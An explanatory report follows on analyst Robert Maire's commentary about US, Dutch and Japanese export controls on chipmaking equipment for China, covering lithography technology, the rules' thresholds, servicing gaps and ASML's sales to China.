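# Robert Maire on whether the Netherlands and Japan matched US restrictions on chipmaking tools for China

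## Robert Maire, the machines at issue and the US rules of October 2022

Robert Maire is a US analyst of the companies that build chipmaking machines. Since 2022 he has written regularly about American efforts to keep these machines out of China, and about whether the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make some of the most important ones, would join those efforts. The best known of these companies is ASML, a Dutch firm that dominates lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Readers need to know what the machines do, who makes them, and which sales the United States stopped in October 2022 to judge how closely the two allies matched it.

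Maire publishes through his firm, Semiconductor Advisors, a registered investment adviser, and his notes also appear on the industry website SemiWiki. In an April 2024 note on SemiWiki, he wrote that he had covered ASML since working on its initial public offering in 1995. In *Is ASML Immune from China Impact?*, Maire (2022) recalled working on the 1996 offering of Cymer, the San Diego company that developed ASML's light sources and that ASML later bought.

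Maire writes for investors, and his firm also sells advice to the industry. In a typical note, he reviews a company's quarter, judges policy in Washington or Beijing, and ends with a view on the shares. He often writes within days of a press report, before any government has published a legal text. In early July 2022, for instance, Bloomberg (2022) reported on a possible ban on sales to China of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older family of lithography tools. Responding on SemiWiki on 10 July, Maire treated the plan as an outright ban on lithography sales, meant to kill China's chip industry, and said it would set that industry back to the 1990s. He called it "beyond hypocritical" to ask this of the Dutch while American firms sold China billions of dollars of their own tools. He also told investors that the 7% fall in ASML's shares was an overreaction, because other customers would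 take any machine China could not buy.

No rule existed yet, and what he described went well beyond anything the US issued that autumn. But he also expected restrictions on American tools to follow, and the US imposed them within three months.

### How the machines print a chip

A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a master pattern called a photomask onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. It exposes one small field, moves the wafer and exposes the next, until a grid of identical chips covers the surface. Other machines then develop the film and etch the pattern into the wafer. The factory, or fab, adds new material and repeats the cycle for the next layer. Each layer must line up with the one below, and engineers measure the accuracy of this alignment, called overlay, in single nanometres.

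The finest detail a scanner can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and k₁ is a factor that reflects how difficult a pattern the process can handle. A chip-industry veteran writing as Lithos Graphien in *Litho World & Commerce* (2023) put the lowest workable k₁ for an immersion scanner at 0.27. With light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, the result is about 38 nanometres.

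An immersion DUV machine achieves that aperture by keeping a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. A dry DUV machine has only air there, which limits the aperture to 1, so the same light cannot print features finer than about 52 nanometres. Some dry machines use longer wavelengths and print coarser features still. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines instead use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the immersion machines' wavelength. They make this light by firing a laser at droplets of tin and steer it with mirrors, because almost every material absorbs it.

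Chipmakers without EUV can still get below the immersion limit by printing one layer in several exposures, a method called multi-patterning. At a resolution of 38 nanometres, lines and the gaps between them are each 38 nanometres wide, so one immersion exposure can repeat lines only every 76 nanometres. If a layer needs parallel lines every 40 nanometres, chipmakers split the design between two masks, each with lines 80 nanometres apart. They print and etch the first set, recoat the wafer, then print and etch the second set shifted by 40 nanometres, which leaves a line every 40 nanometres.

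The fab has now paid for a second mask, a second pass through the scanner and a second round of etching. The second exposure also adds a risk of misalignment. If it lands 4 nanometres off, the lines sit alternately 36 and 44 nanometres apart, and some circuits may fail.

The risk grows quickly with the number of passes. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, wrote in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that a modern 7nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. ("7nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation, or node, and not necessarily the size of any part of the chip.) On the dozen or so most critical layers, an immersion machine has to make two to four exposures where EUV could make one. If, for illustration, each exposure left 99 chips in 100 intact, 12 exposures would leave 89% of the chips working and 48 would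 leave 62%.

Real processes can perform far worse. AEI cited estimates that the 5nm process at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, costs 40 to 50% more than the equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC and has yields as low as 20%. SMIC still sold 7nm chips in 2022 without any EUV machines.

A fab can recover some of the lost accuracy by printing all of a wafer's critical layers on the same scanner. Most fabs send a wafer through any of several matched scanners, which keeps production moving but, according to Graphien, nearly doubles the overlay error. A fab can also take more measurements, or strip and reprint a layer that came out badly, though a fab that reprints 30% of its work needs 30% more scanners. All of these remedies cost money, which a subsidised chipmaker may be willing to spend.

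The processors that train and run AI models are logic chips made at these advanced nodes, so a country cut off from EUV can make them only by multi-patterning on immersion machines. The number of AI chips that companies such as Huawei can produce in China therefore depends partly on the number and quality of the immersion scanners in Chinese fabs.

### Who makes the tools

Lithography is one of many steps in chipmaking. Multi-patterning also adds work for the other machines, because each extra exposure requires more etching, more measurement and often more deposition of material. Eight companies matter most here.

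| Country | Company | Main machines |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML | EUV, immersion DUV and dry DUV scanners |
| Netherlands | ASM International | Deposition |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron | Deposition, etching, photoresist processing |
| Japan | Nikon | Immersion and dry DUV scanners |
| Japan | Canon | Dry DUV scanners |
| United States | Applied Materials | Deposition, etching and other process tools |
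| United States | Lam Research | Deposition and etching |
| United States | KLA | Inspection and measurement |

ASML alone makes EUV machines, and AEI put its share of immersion DUV shipments at 90%. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), put the combined Dutch and Japanese share of the world market for scanners and steppers, a simpler type of machine, at more than 99% in 2019. American companies were the exclusive or dominant suppliers of several kinds of deposition, etching and process control equipment, so neither the United States nor the Dutch and Japanese could shut China out of advanced chipmaking for long without the other side.

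The Dutch government had already stopped granting licences for EUV exports to China in 2019, under pressure from the Trump administration, though DUV sales continued. Maire had covered that story too, in a SemiWiki note that drew on a Reuters report and asked whether ASML was the "first clandestine shot" in an American war on China's chips.

### What the United States restricted in October 2022

American controls had been growing for about four years before October 2022. They began with bans on unlicensed sales to particular companies, first ZTE and then Huawei (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). Nellis, Freifeld and Alper (2022) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules*, that earlier in 2022 the Commerce Department had also sent KLA, Lam and Applied Materials letters that effectively made them stop shipping equipment to wholly Chinese-owned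 factories producing advanced logic chips. Maire had flagged this to his readers in his August 2022 note on KLA on SemiWiki, which mentioned the government's "notice" about China and 14nm.

The rules of 7 October 2022 turned those letters into general law and went much further. They drew a line for each main type of chip:

- logic chips at 16nm or 14nm and below;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18nm and below;
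- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

The rules were stricter for machines that had no use below those lines. American sellers needed a licence to ship 11 types of equipment useful only for advanced chips to anyone in China. Officials would apply a presumption of denial to sales to Chinese-owned companies, which CSIS called a ban in practice. They would review sales to foreign-owned factories in China case by case, and Taiwanese and South Korean companies soon received one-year authorisations to keep buying.

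A much longer list of machines can make both old and new chips. The restrictions on these depended on the factory, so applying them required knowing what each plant made. SMIC's 14nm plants faced a presumption of denial on everything, while its 28nm plants could still buy ordinary equipment without a licence.

The same restrictions covered components and expertise. From 12 October, "US persons", a term that includes green card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States, needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China. Semiconductor Digest described a wave of American staff leaving Chinese chip companies within days. Washington also used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign goods that depend on American technology, to restrict certain advanced chips made abroad with American equipment. It did not apply such a rule to Dutch and Japanese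 chipmaking tools in general.

CSIS gave two reasons why the United States acted before its allies. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, so waiting for allies would have lost time. The administration also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself, which partly answers Maire's complaint of July.

The danger was that other suppliers would replace the American ones. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Few substitutes were ready in October 2022, but the absence of American competitors in China might have made it worth developing some. McGarry (2022) reported in *Semiconductor Export Restrictions Could Harm U.S. Companies, Industry Says* that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the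 US trade body, complained that the United States had acted alone and that its allies were not yet "on board". Washington reached an understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments in January 2023.

Until then, Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China a lot of chipmaking equipment. Tokyo Electron and ASM International could sell process tools to fabs that Lam and Applied Materials had to refuse, as long as the tools were outside US jurisdiction. ASML and Nikon could sell immersion scanners.

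Even the American definition of a restricted scanner did not cover those machines. It applied to scanners with a resolution of 45 nanometres or less. The machines can print at 38, but Graphien pointed out that the rule fixed k₁ at 0.35, which gives a calculated resolution of 50 nanometres. The restrictions on advanced factories could still apply to a DUV machine if it fell under US jurisdiction. Bloomberg's *ASML Sees 'Fairly Limited' Impact From Latest US Curbs on China* (2022) quotes ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, who attributed the "fairly limited" direct impact to ASML's being a European company with little US technology in its machines. The company did tell its US staff to stop servicing customers in China.

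### Maire's first estimates of the cost

In his first response, *Semiconductor China Syndrome Meltdown and Mayhem*, published on 13 October 2022, Maire called the rules a "100 page nuke", but his underlying argument was calmer. Recalling his work on SMIC's share offering, he wrote that China had once been limited to "N-2", two generations behind the leading edge, and that market forces had kept it about there since. On that view, the government was formalizing a gap that already existed. This fits poorly with his claim in the same note that the rules were like an oil embargo "but even worse".

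He was more accurate about the uncertainty. He called 14nm "a very fuzzy line", because machines decades old can help to make a 14nm chip, and he could not tell how broadly Commerce would apply the rules. He wrote that the effect could range from almost nothing to a virtual ban on business with China, and that nobody would know until officials began to grant or refuse licences. The published text left less room for interpretation than he suggested, since it separated the 11 restricted types from everything else. But he was right that interpretation would affect sales. In April 2023 Lam told investors that a US clarification now let it ship some products it had written off, according to AllMind AI's *LRCX Q3 2023 Earnings Call*.

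Three days after that first note, Maire (2022) warned in *Chip Train Wreck Worsens* that equipment makers would lose much of their biggest market just as TSMC, their largest customer, cut its spending. He expected companies to lower their forecasts for the December quarter, with revenue cuts of "20% or so" in some cases. He also worried that China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, or the power supplies that Applied Materials and Lam bought from a factory there.

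The companies' own figures for the China rules alone were smaller. S&P Global reported that Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million, give or take $150 million, in a quarter when it forecast sales of $6.4 billion. The loss would be roughly 6% of those sales. KLA said much of its Chinese business was in older nodes.

Lam had the most to lose. Its chief executive, Tim Archer, told investors on 19 October to expect $2 billion to $2.5 billion in lost revenue in 2023. Maire's *LRCX down from here* (2022) repeated Lam's forecast eight days later as "China down $2-$2.5B in 2023". According to *Chip industry's China crisis hammers Lam but may spare ASML*, a Bloomberg report carried by Air Freight News (2022), China supplied about 30% of Lam's sales, and analysts expected total sales of more than $18 billion for the year. The loss would come to between 11 and 14% of Lam's revenue, and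 up to nearly half of its sales in China.

Maire expected an effect on ASML of 5% or less in 2023. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, had similarly put the indirect effect at about 5% of the company's €38 billion order backlog. That comes to about €1.9 billion of orders, which Maire thought other customers would gladly take over. He disagreed with ASML about the American content of its machines. It might be small, he wrote, but it included the light source, the most critical part. He was also "relatively certain" that Washington had attached conditions when it let ASML buy Cymer, though he cited no document. If he was right, the US had more hold over ASML than the company's reassurances implied.

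The rules were also only part of Lam's trouble. The company expected worldwide spending on chipmaking equipment to fall by more than 20% in 2023, mainly because memory makers were working off unsold stock. When Lam cut its outlook and workforce in late January, Maire (2023) called memory "the culprit" in *Lam chops guidance, outlook, headcount*. Meanwhile, Chinese demand for the tools that remained legal was about to surge.

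## What the Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 covered

In late January 2023 the press reported that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict exports of more chipmaking equipment to China. Maire responded on SemiWiki on 1 February, before any of the three governments had published terms. He thought the coalition was probably "a very effective way to shut China out" of advanced chipmaking, and that China would need decades to copy the three countries' tools.

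The reports mentioned immersion DUV scanners, though Maire warned that "we have yet to see the details". Without these scanners, he reasoned, Chinese fabs could not use multi-patterning to approach EUV dimensions "even at ridiculously low yields", and would fall back to about 28nm. He also expected the restrictions to spread to the machines that work alongside the scanners. KLA would lose sales of inspection tools of the same generation, and Tokyo Electron would lose sales of track machines, which coat wafers with photoresist and develop it. ASM International would probably lose sales of atomic layer deposition (ALD) tools, which build up films one atomic layer at a time.

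The details came out over the next five months. Both allies restricted more than lithography, as Maire expected, but neither banned immersion machines as a class.

### Japan's 23 items

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. The licence requirement applies regardless of destination, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), although press reports often described the rules as aimed at China. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* (2023) reports that exporters have an easier application process for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. The rules do not name China, but they treat it less favourably because it is not among the 42.

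Most of the items on Japan's list are process tools. Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023) lists 11 items for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. DIGITIMES, drawing on Japanese press reports, expected the rules to affect about ten suppliers, including Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric and Ulvac. It linked most of the items to the 10–14nm nodes and below. Maire had imagined restrictions on the whole immersion generation, which would have covered much older equipment.

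The Japanese wording also influenced the American rules. In *Tech War or Phony War?* (2023), Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School wrote that when the United States revised its controls in October 2023, it harmonised some of the text with Japan's. The test for some equipment changed from what a machine was "capable of" to what it was "designed for", which was Japan's looser standard. A seller could then hope for a licence for a tool that worked at an advanced node, provided it had not been designed specifically for that node.

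### The Dutch overlay test

The Dutch government announced its plans on 8 March 2023. The same day, ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that the restrictions would cover only the "most advanced" immersion machines. The company took that phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later models, and added that less advanced immersion tools served makers of mature chips well.

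The final order proved ASML right. The government published it on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. The legal text, in Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the official gazette, covers any scanner with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which includes EUV. A scanner with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more needs a licence if it meets both of these conditions:

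- a calculated resolution of 45 nanometres or less;
- a "dedicated chuck overlay", the overlay between two patterns printed on the same machine, of 1.50 nanometres or less.

The order's resolution formula uses a k₁ of 0.25, the physical limit. It gives about 36 nanometres for an immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35, which meets the first condition, and about 52 nanometres for a good dry machine with an aperture of 0.93, which does not. The Dutch rule therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones, though Fuller called it nonsensical because immersion scanners cannot actually print that finely. The American formula of 2022 had not restricted any immersion scanners.

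The overlay condition then separates newer immersion machines from older ones, and leaves out ASML's 1970i and 1980i, which were not obsolete. In a SemiWiki forum discussion that Chen (2023) started, *ASML to undergo export restrictions in September*, one participant quoted ASML's description of the 1980Di, which "addresses multiple patterning requirements". Fuller wrote that the machine could still make logic chips down to 10nm. China therefore kept access to a scanner that could make chips much more advanced than the 28nm Maire had forecast.

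The order also covered the thin films that protect EUV photomasks and some deposition equipment, including ALD tools for the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage. Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* confirmed that ASM International would need licences too. Maire had named the right company, but the order restricted only one specialised use of ALD.

*Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) describes the Dutch measure as "country-neutral". It applies to all exports outside the EU. Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher cited national security in the announcement. Officials expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that.

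### How the rules compare and how they changed

| Rule | Machines covered | Overlay threshold | Buyers covered | Servicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 2022 | 11 types of advanced equipment; in practice no immersion scanners | None that caught immersion scanners | All of China for the 11 types; advanced fabs for other US tools | US persons need a licence to support advanced fabs |
| Japan, July 2023 | 23 types, mostly process tools | Baker McKenzie lists no figure | All destinations, with an easier process for 42 | Licence for software designed for the listed machines |
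| Netherlands, September 2023 | EUV, NXT:2000i and later, some deposition tools | 1.50 nm or less | All destinations outside the EU | Licence for special parts, software and technology |
| US, October 2023 | Adds NXT:2000i and later, 1970i and 1980i | 1.5 nm, with a second band up to 2.4 nm | All of China for the first band; certain advanced fabs for the second | As in 2022 |
| Netherlands, September 2024 | Adds 1970i and 1980i | Up to 2.40 nm | All destinations outside the EU | Extends to parts and software for these models |

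When the US revised its rules in October 2023, it adopted the Dutch threshold and went beyond it. Fuller reported that the revision also lowered the share of American content that could bring a foreign scanner under US control, from 25% to anything above zero. ASML now needed a Dutch licence for its newer immersion machines and an American one to supply older models to some Chinese factories. According to Domino Theory, members of the Dutch parliament complained that the country's "economic jewels" were "being thrown away".

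The Dutch government took over that licensing in September 2024. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) added scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. ASML (2024) announced the same day that it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences for the 1970i and 1980i.

On paper, the Dutch requirement was now broader than the American one it replaced, because it applied to every buyer outside the EU and not just to certain fabs. But it did not oblige the government to refuse anyone, so a Chinese fab making mature chips could still hope to buy a 1980i. The Government of the Netherlands promised in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) to assess applications case by case and stated that "this is not an export ban".

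A further amendment took effect on 1 April 2025. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) extended the licence requirement to:

- inspection systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on 300mm wafers;
- certain tools that measure overlay to within half a nanometre;
- more kinds of deposition and cleaning equipment;
- software that optimises patterns for DUV photomasks;
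- upgrades that make a restricted scanner at least 1% faster.

Maire had predicted in February 2023 that limits on immersion scanners would lead to limits on inspection tools. They did in the Netherlands, two years later. The item on upgrades also addressed Graphien's point, made in *Lithography* in 2024, that the controls restricted a scanner's overlay but not how many wafers it could process in an hour.

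In November 2025 the EU added the scanners at or below 1.50 nanometres to its common control list, so all member states now require licences for them. The 1970i and 1980i stayed on the national Dutch list (*Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*, Staatscourant, 2025).

### Servicing and the gaps that remain

The Dutch and Japanese rules matched the American ones less closely on servicing. The US restriction on "US persons" led American companies to stop all maintenance, on site and remote, at advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch order requires licences for specially designed parts, software and the technology needed to use a restricted machine, but it does not list engineers' labour. Graphien understated the order when he wrote that Dutch licences cover only physical goods, but he was right that there was a gap for services.

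In August 2024 the Dutch government seemed ready to narrow the gap with US restrictions. van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Netherlands would not renew ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines in China, or to supply parts for them, after the end of the year. In September, Domino Theory reported that officials had confirmed that the new controls covered parts and software updates.

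Any effect would have been slow. Graphien estimated that immersion scanners can run for months without maintenance and much longer before they need a spare part, so he expected the restricted machines to keep working "well into 2025 and perhaps beyond". He also suggested that ASML could use a software update to worsen a machine's overlay to 2.5 nanometres, just outside the restricted range, and keep supporting it. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, objected that if the company stopped servicing its machines, it would no longer know where they were or what Chinese fabs were doing with them.

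ASML and other allied companies apparently kept servicing chipmaking tools in China. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in his November 2025 statement to Congress, *Protecting the Foundation*, that the allies "largely do not restrict servicing" and that their companies still had staff at SMIC and Huawei sites. He thought China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML.

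McGuire was arguing for tougher controls, but he credited the allies with matching the American list of tools restricted throughout China. The main differences he found were in the rules on sales to advanced Chinese fabs and to Chinese toolmakers. The United States blocks shipments of all American tools, even ordinary ones, to advanced Chinese fabs, while the allies restrict only certain advanced tools there. The allies also let their companies sell most components to Chinese toolmakers, many of which the US has blacklisted. Both the American and the allied rules still let China buy some immersion scanners.

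That last gap was still open in 2026. In April, van Gerven's *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (2026) described ASML's immersion exports as only partially restricted. After ASML's second-quarter results, TrendForce (2026) noted that the company's remaining system sales to China were mostly older DUV machines. The Dutch government formally rejected a US bill that would cover every immersion scanner, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) quoted the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, telling parliament that the bill goes "far, far too far".

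### Huawei's 7nm chip

Huawei launched its Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023, days before the Dutch order took effect. The research firm TechInsights took one apart, and James reported in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that SMIC had made the processor on its second-generation 7nm process, using multi-patterning and no EUV.

On 20 September, Maire (2023) argued in *Has U.S. already lost Chip war to China?* that the chip shocked people only because they had wrongly assumed that 7nm required EUV. The leading chipmakers had worked on two versions of that node in parallel, one with EUV and one with multi-patterning, because nobody knew whether EUV would be ready. Engineers who moved from TSMC to SMIC had probably taken knowledge of the multi-patterning version with them. James supports the main point, noting that TSMC and Intel had both made 7nm products without EUV.

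Maire told readers not to be surprised if SMIC reached 5nm too, at higher cost and probably with lower yields. He also concluded that the sanctions must be "very porous", because SMIC could not have made 7nm chips without advanced deposition, etching and measuring tools. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA were still shipping large volumes to China. He wrote that some of their tools differed from more capable versions only by a "software switch".

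The chip is weaker evidence of this than he thought. SMIC had already sold 7nm chips in 2022 and could have made the Huawei processor partly with tools it bought before the American rules. We can also learn almost nothing from the chip about the Japanese and Dutch rules, which were then only weeks old or not yet in force. Still, Fuller reached a similar conclusion on other grounds. He called the chip "a direct result of loose licensing", and described SMIC ordering equipment for its older fabs that only its advanced Shanghai fab could plausibly use. His account of the licensing relies on an unnamed source close to American toolmakers. If it is correct, part of the problem was how officials applied the rules, and better definitions alone would not fix that.

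Maire went too far in claiming that the United States had "already lost the war" if its aim was to keep China out of 5G and AI. McGuire estimated in 2025 that China's best AI chips had about a fifth of the processing power of the best American ones. He also found that China's lag in making logic chips had grown from two generations in 2019 to three. Maire was even more speculative about Taiwan, suggesting that China, with its own 7nm production, could now withstand the destruction of Taiwan's fabs better than the United States could.

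Maire predicted tighter sanctions on all the toolmakers, "not just on ASML". Washington revised its rules four weeks later, but Fuller reads the changes as tightening them mainly for lithography and narrowing many of the definitions for other tools.

### Maire's remedies

Maire wanted the United States to restrict deposition, etching and measuring tools as well as scanners, arguing that China could develop one kind of machine more easily than all of them at once. According to Fuller, Chinese suppliers' share of deposition purchases by domestic contract chipmakers rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, while they had made almost no progress in lithography or in the harder kinds of measurement. This suggests that broader restrictions would hurt China most where it has no suppliers of its own, but could give Chinese toolmakers more customers elsewhere.

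He also proposed limiting China to equipment for 200mm wafers, which are older and smaller than the 300mm wafers that advanced fabs use. He called this the only sure way to limit the technology, because inspectors can easily check a wafer's size and software can't change it. McGuire later gave Congress a very similar recommendation, to restrict all equipment that can process 300mm wafers. He acknowledged that most fabs at 90nm and below use such tools. The cap would therefore stop much of China's production of ordinary chips from growing. McGuire wanted this, but it goes far beyond the aims of the 2022 rules.

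### The nodes he expected

In three notes, Maire estimated the most advanced chips China could make under different bans. If China lost only EUV, it could make 7nm chips and eventually 5nm. If it also lost immersion machines, it would fall back to about 28nm. In July 2022, he wrote on SemiWiki that a ban on all lithography tools would leave it at 250nm.

The EUV forecast has been largely accurate. McGuire wrote in late 2025 that China still could not produce anything better than 7nm at scale. SMIC has a 5nm process, but AEI cited its high costs and low yields, which match Maire's description of a node that was "doable" at a high price.

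The 28nm forecast is untested because no government has imposed the ban it assumed, but there are reasons to doubt it. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, written just after the January agreement, calculated what older machines could do with quadruple patterning, in which deposition and etching turn each printed line into four. A 7nm chip needs metal lines every 40 nanometres, so the scanner only has to print lines every 160 nanometres, each 80 nanometres wide. A dry machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 0.93 can do that at a k₁ of 0.385, well above the physical limit. Even scanners with a wavelength of 248 nanometres could print the lines of a 14nm-class chip. SemiAnalysis estimated that doubling the cost of lithography at that node would raise the cost of each wafer by only about 19%.

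These calculations cover line spacing but not overlay, and SemiAnalysis gave no example of a fab making 7nm chips this way. Maire may have been right about what a fab could "reasonably" do. But Fuller also expected a less severe setback. He thought strict licensing of all scanners with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres, together with the gradual wear of unserviced machines, would push China back to 14nm. Graphien gave the same node, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Fuller had drawn on Graphien's earlier work.

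The closest comparison for a ban on all lithography is McGuire's estimate that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make 90nm chips. That is considerably more advanced than Maire's figure of 250nm, but in 2023 Fuller found no evidence that China's leading scanner maker could support mass production even at 90nm.

All of these limits apply to a fab that has to start from nothing, but Chinese companies already had equipment. SemiAnalysis counted more than a hundred DUV machines at SMIC alone in early 2023. It estimated that SMIC could process well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7nm if it moved those machines from other work.

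## ASML's shipments to China before and after the rules took effect

After the January 2023 agreement, Chinese chipmakers had most of a year to buy more scanners. ASML's sales to China rose steeply in that time. They stayed high well into 2024, which makes it harder to tell how much of the buying was a rush to beat the rules.

### Eleven months from agreement to enforcement

The January agreement did not itself restrict ASML, which could ship any DUV machine to China without a Dutch licence until a Dutch order came into force. When the government announced its plans on 8 March, ASML told investors in a statement reprinted by TechPowerUp that "it will take time" to turn them into legislation. It expected no material effect on its 2023 results.

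When the government published the order on 30 June, buyers learned exactly which models would need a licence, and they had two more months before it took effect on 1 September. China's imports of Dutch lithography machines from January to July came to $2.58 billion, 64.8% more than a year earlier, according to a news story that Macron (2023), a member of a Dutch investors' forum, reposted. The imports in those seven months exceeded ASML's earlier forecast of its sales to China for the whole year.

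ASML continued deliveries after 1 September because it had licences to ship restricted machines until the end of the year. Around 1 January 2024, the Dutch government partly withdrew one of those licences. According to Fortune (2024), the measures took full effect on the same date, eleven months after the agreement.

ASML's sales figures do not show how many restricted machines reached China in those months. ASML (2023) told investors in July 2023 that it planned to ship more than 375 DUV machines worldwide that year, over a quarter of them immersion models. That implies at least 94 immersion machines for all customers, some of them older models that did not yet need a Dutch licence.

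Maire wrote about this gap on SemiWiki on 9 October 2023, while it was still open. He said ASML still had "many DUV tools in the pipeline destined for China" and suggested that the United States stop them before they shipped. He expected toolmakers to "scream bloody murder" at the idea. The partial withdrawal of the licence three months later was a small step towards what he had suggested.

In the same note, he said he had heard that Chinese companies were still buying KLA's inspection tools but were also buying less capable ones from outside the United States, perhaps because they expected to have access to those for longer. If this hearsay is true, Chinese buyers doubted that the allies would match US restrictions.

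### China's share of ASML's sales

Apricitas' *The US-China Chip War is Escalating* put China at 29% of ASML's system sales (its sales of machines) in 2023, up from 14% in 2022. ASML's annual report, quoted by TechPowerUp, put China's 2023 share of total sales, which also include servicing and upgrades, at 26.3%, second to Taiwan's.

The quarterly figures below are shares of system sales. Those for 2022 come from Computable, a Belgian technology magazine; those for the first half of 2023 from Lu (2023), in *ASML Q2 2023 results show shipment to China speeding up*; and those for the third quarter of 2023 from Bits&Chips. Later figures come from the Financial Times' *ASML's poor quarter is not a good reason to fret*, the investment firm Quilter (2025) and ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025). The last figure, for 2026, is a reported one.

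| Quarter | China's share of system sales | Dutch rules at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 10% | Only EUV restricted |
| Q1 2023 | 8% | New restrictions agreed and announced |
| Q2 2023 | 24% | Order published on the last day of the quarter |
| Q3 2023 | 46% | Licences required from 1 September |
| Q1 2024 | 49% | Restrictions on the newest immersion machines fully in effect |
| Q3 2024 | 47% | 1970i and 1980i added in September |
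| Q4 2024 | 27% | Both groups of immersion machines need Dutch licences |
| Q3 2025 | 42% | Same scanners restricted |
| Q2 2026 | 14% | Same scanners restricted |

China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024 and 33% in 2025. Its share can change sharply from one quarter to the next for reasons unrelated to the rules. For example, it rose to 42% in the third quarter of 2025, although the Netherlands had not relaxed any of its rules.

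ASML expects about 20% of its total sales in 2026 to come from China, according to Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. The company gave that forecast in October with its third-quarter results, which included record total sales of €11.7 billion.

Maire told investors on SemiWiki in April 2024 that ASML's sales to China were below their 2023 peak, even though China's share of system sales had risen to 49% in the first quarter of 2024. He explained that the share had grown because customers elsewhere had cut back more. Fortune reported figures that support him. ASML's sales to China fell about 14%, from €2.2 billion in the last quarter of 2023 to €1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2024. The €1.9 billion was 49% of system sales but only about 36% of the quarter's total sales of €5.3 billion.

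### Stockpiling and old orders

ASML attributed the surge mainly to filling old orders. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, told investors in July 2023 that the company had met "significantly less than 50%" of Chinese demand over the previous two years. Other customers were now delaying their purchases, so Chinese fabs could take the available machines. The annual report described this as a chance to "backfill" orders for mature and mid-critical chips. Computable added that many new Chinese fabs had recently been completed and were also buying software to get more chips out of their machines.

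Sales across the wider market fit this account. In the third quarter of 2023, worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment fell by 11% from a year earlier while sales in China rose by 42%, Bits&Chips reported. China's share of the world market passed 40% for the first time. Those figures imply that sales to the rest of the world fell by almost 30%, so ASML and its competitors had plenty of capacity to offer Chinese buyers.

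Part of the increase in ASML's revenue also came from a change in accounting. The company had agreed with customers on a shorter acceptance test, which let it record revenue when a machine shipped instead of after the customer had installed and approved it. ASML expected this to add about €700 million to its sales in 2023.

But stockpiling clearly played a part too. Fortune described Chinese chipmakers rushing to get advanced machines before the limits took effect. Butts (2023) reported in July that ASML expected both geopolitical tensions and demand for mature chips to sustain Chinese purchases. In *China's hoard of chip-making tools*, published in November, Addison (2023) imagined a Chinese warehouse full of crated foreign equipment and asked whether it held treasures or just expensive spare parts.

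The two explanations overlap. A company that expects restrictions may order more machines than it needs, and if ASML takes two years to deliver them, the orders stay in its backlog until then. CSIS found that Chinese companies were already buying ahead of expected controls in 2022. ASML's backlog therefore explains why deliveries jumped in 2023, but not why customers had placed the orders.

ASML's sales to China fell by 14% after the January 2024 deadline. They should have fallen much further if Chinese buyers had mainly been rushing to get the newest immersion machines. The Financial Times attributed China's high share of ASML's sales to purchases of older equipment that the rules did not restrict, so most of the demand was evidently for machines that China could still buy.

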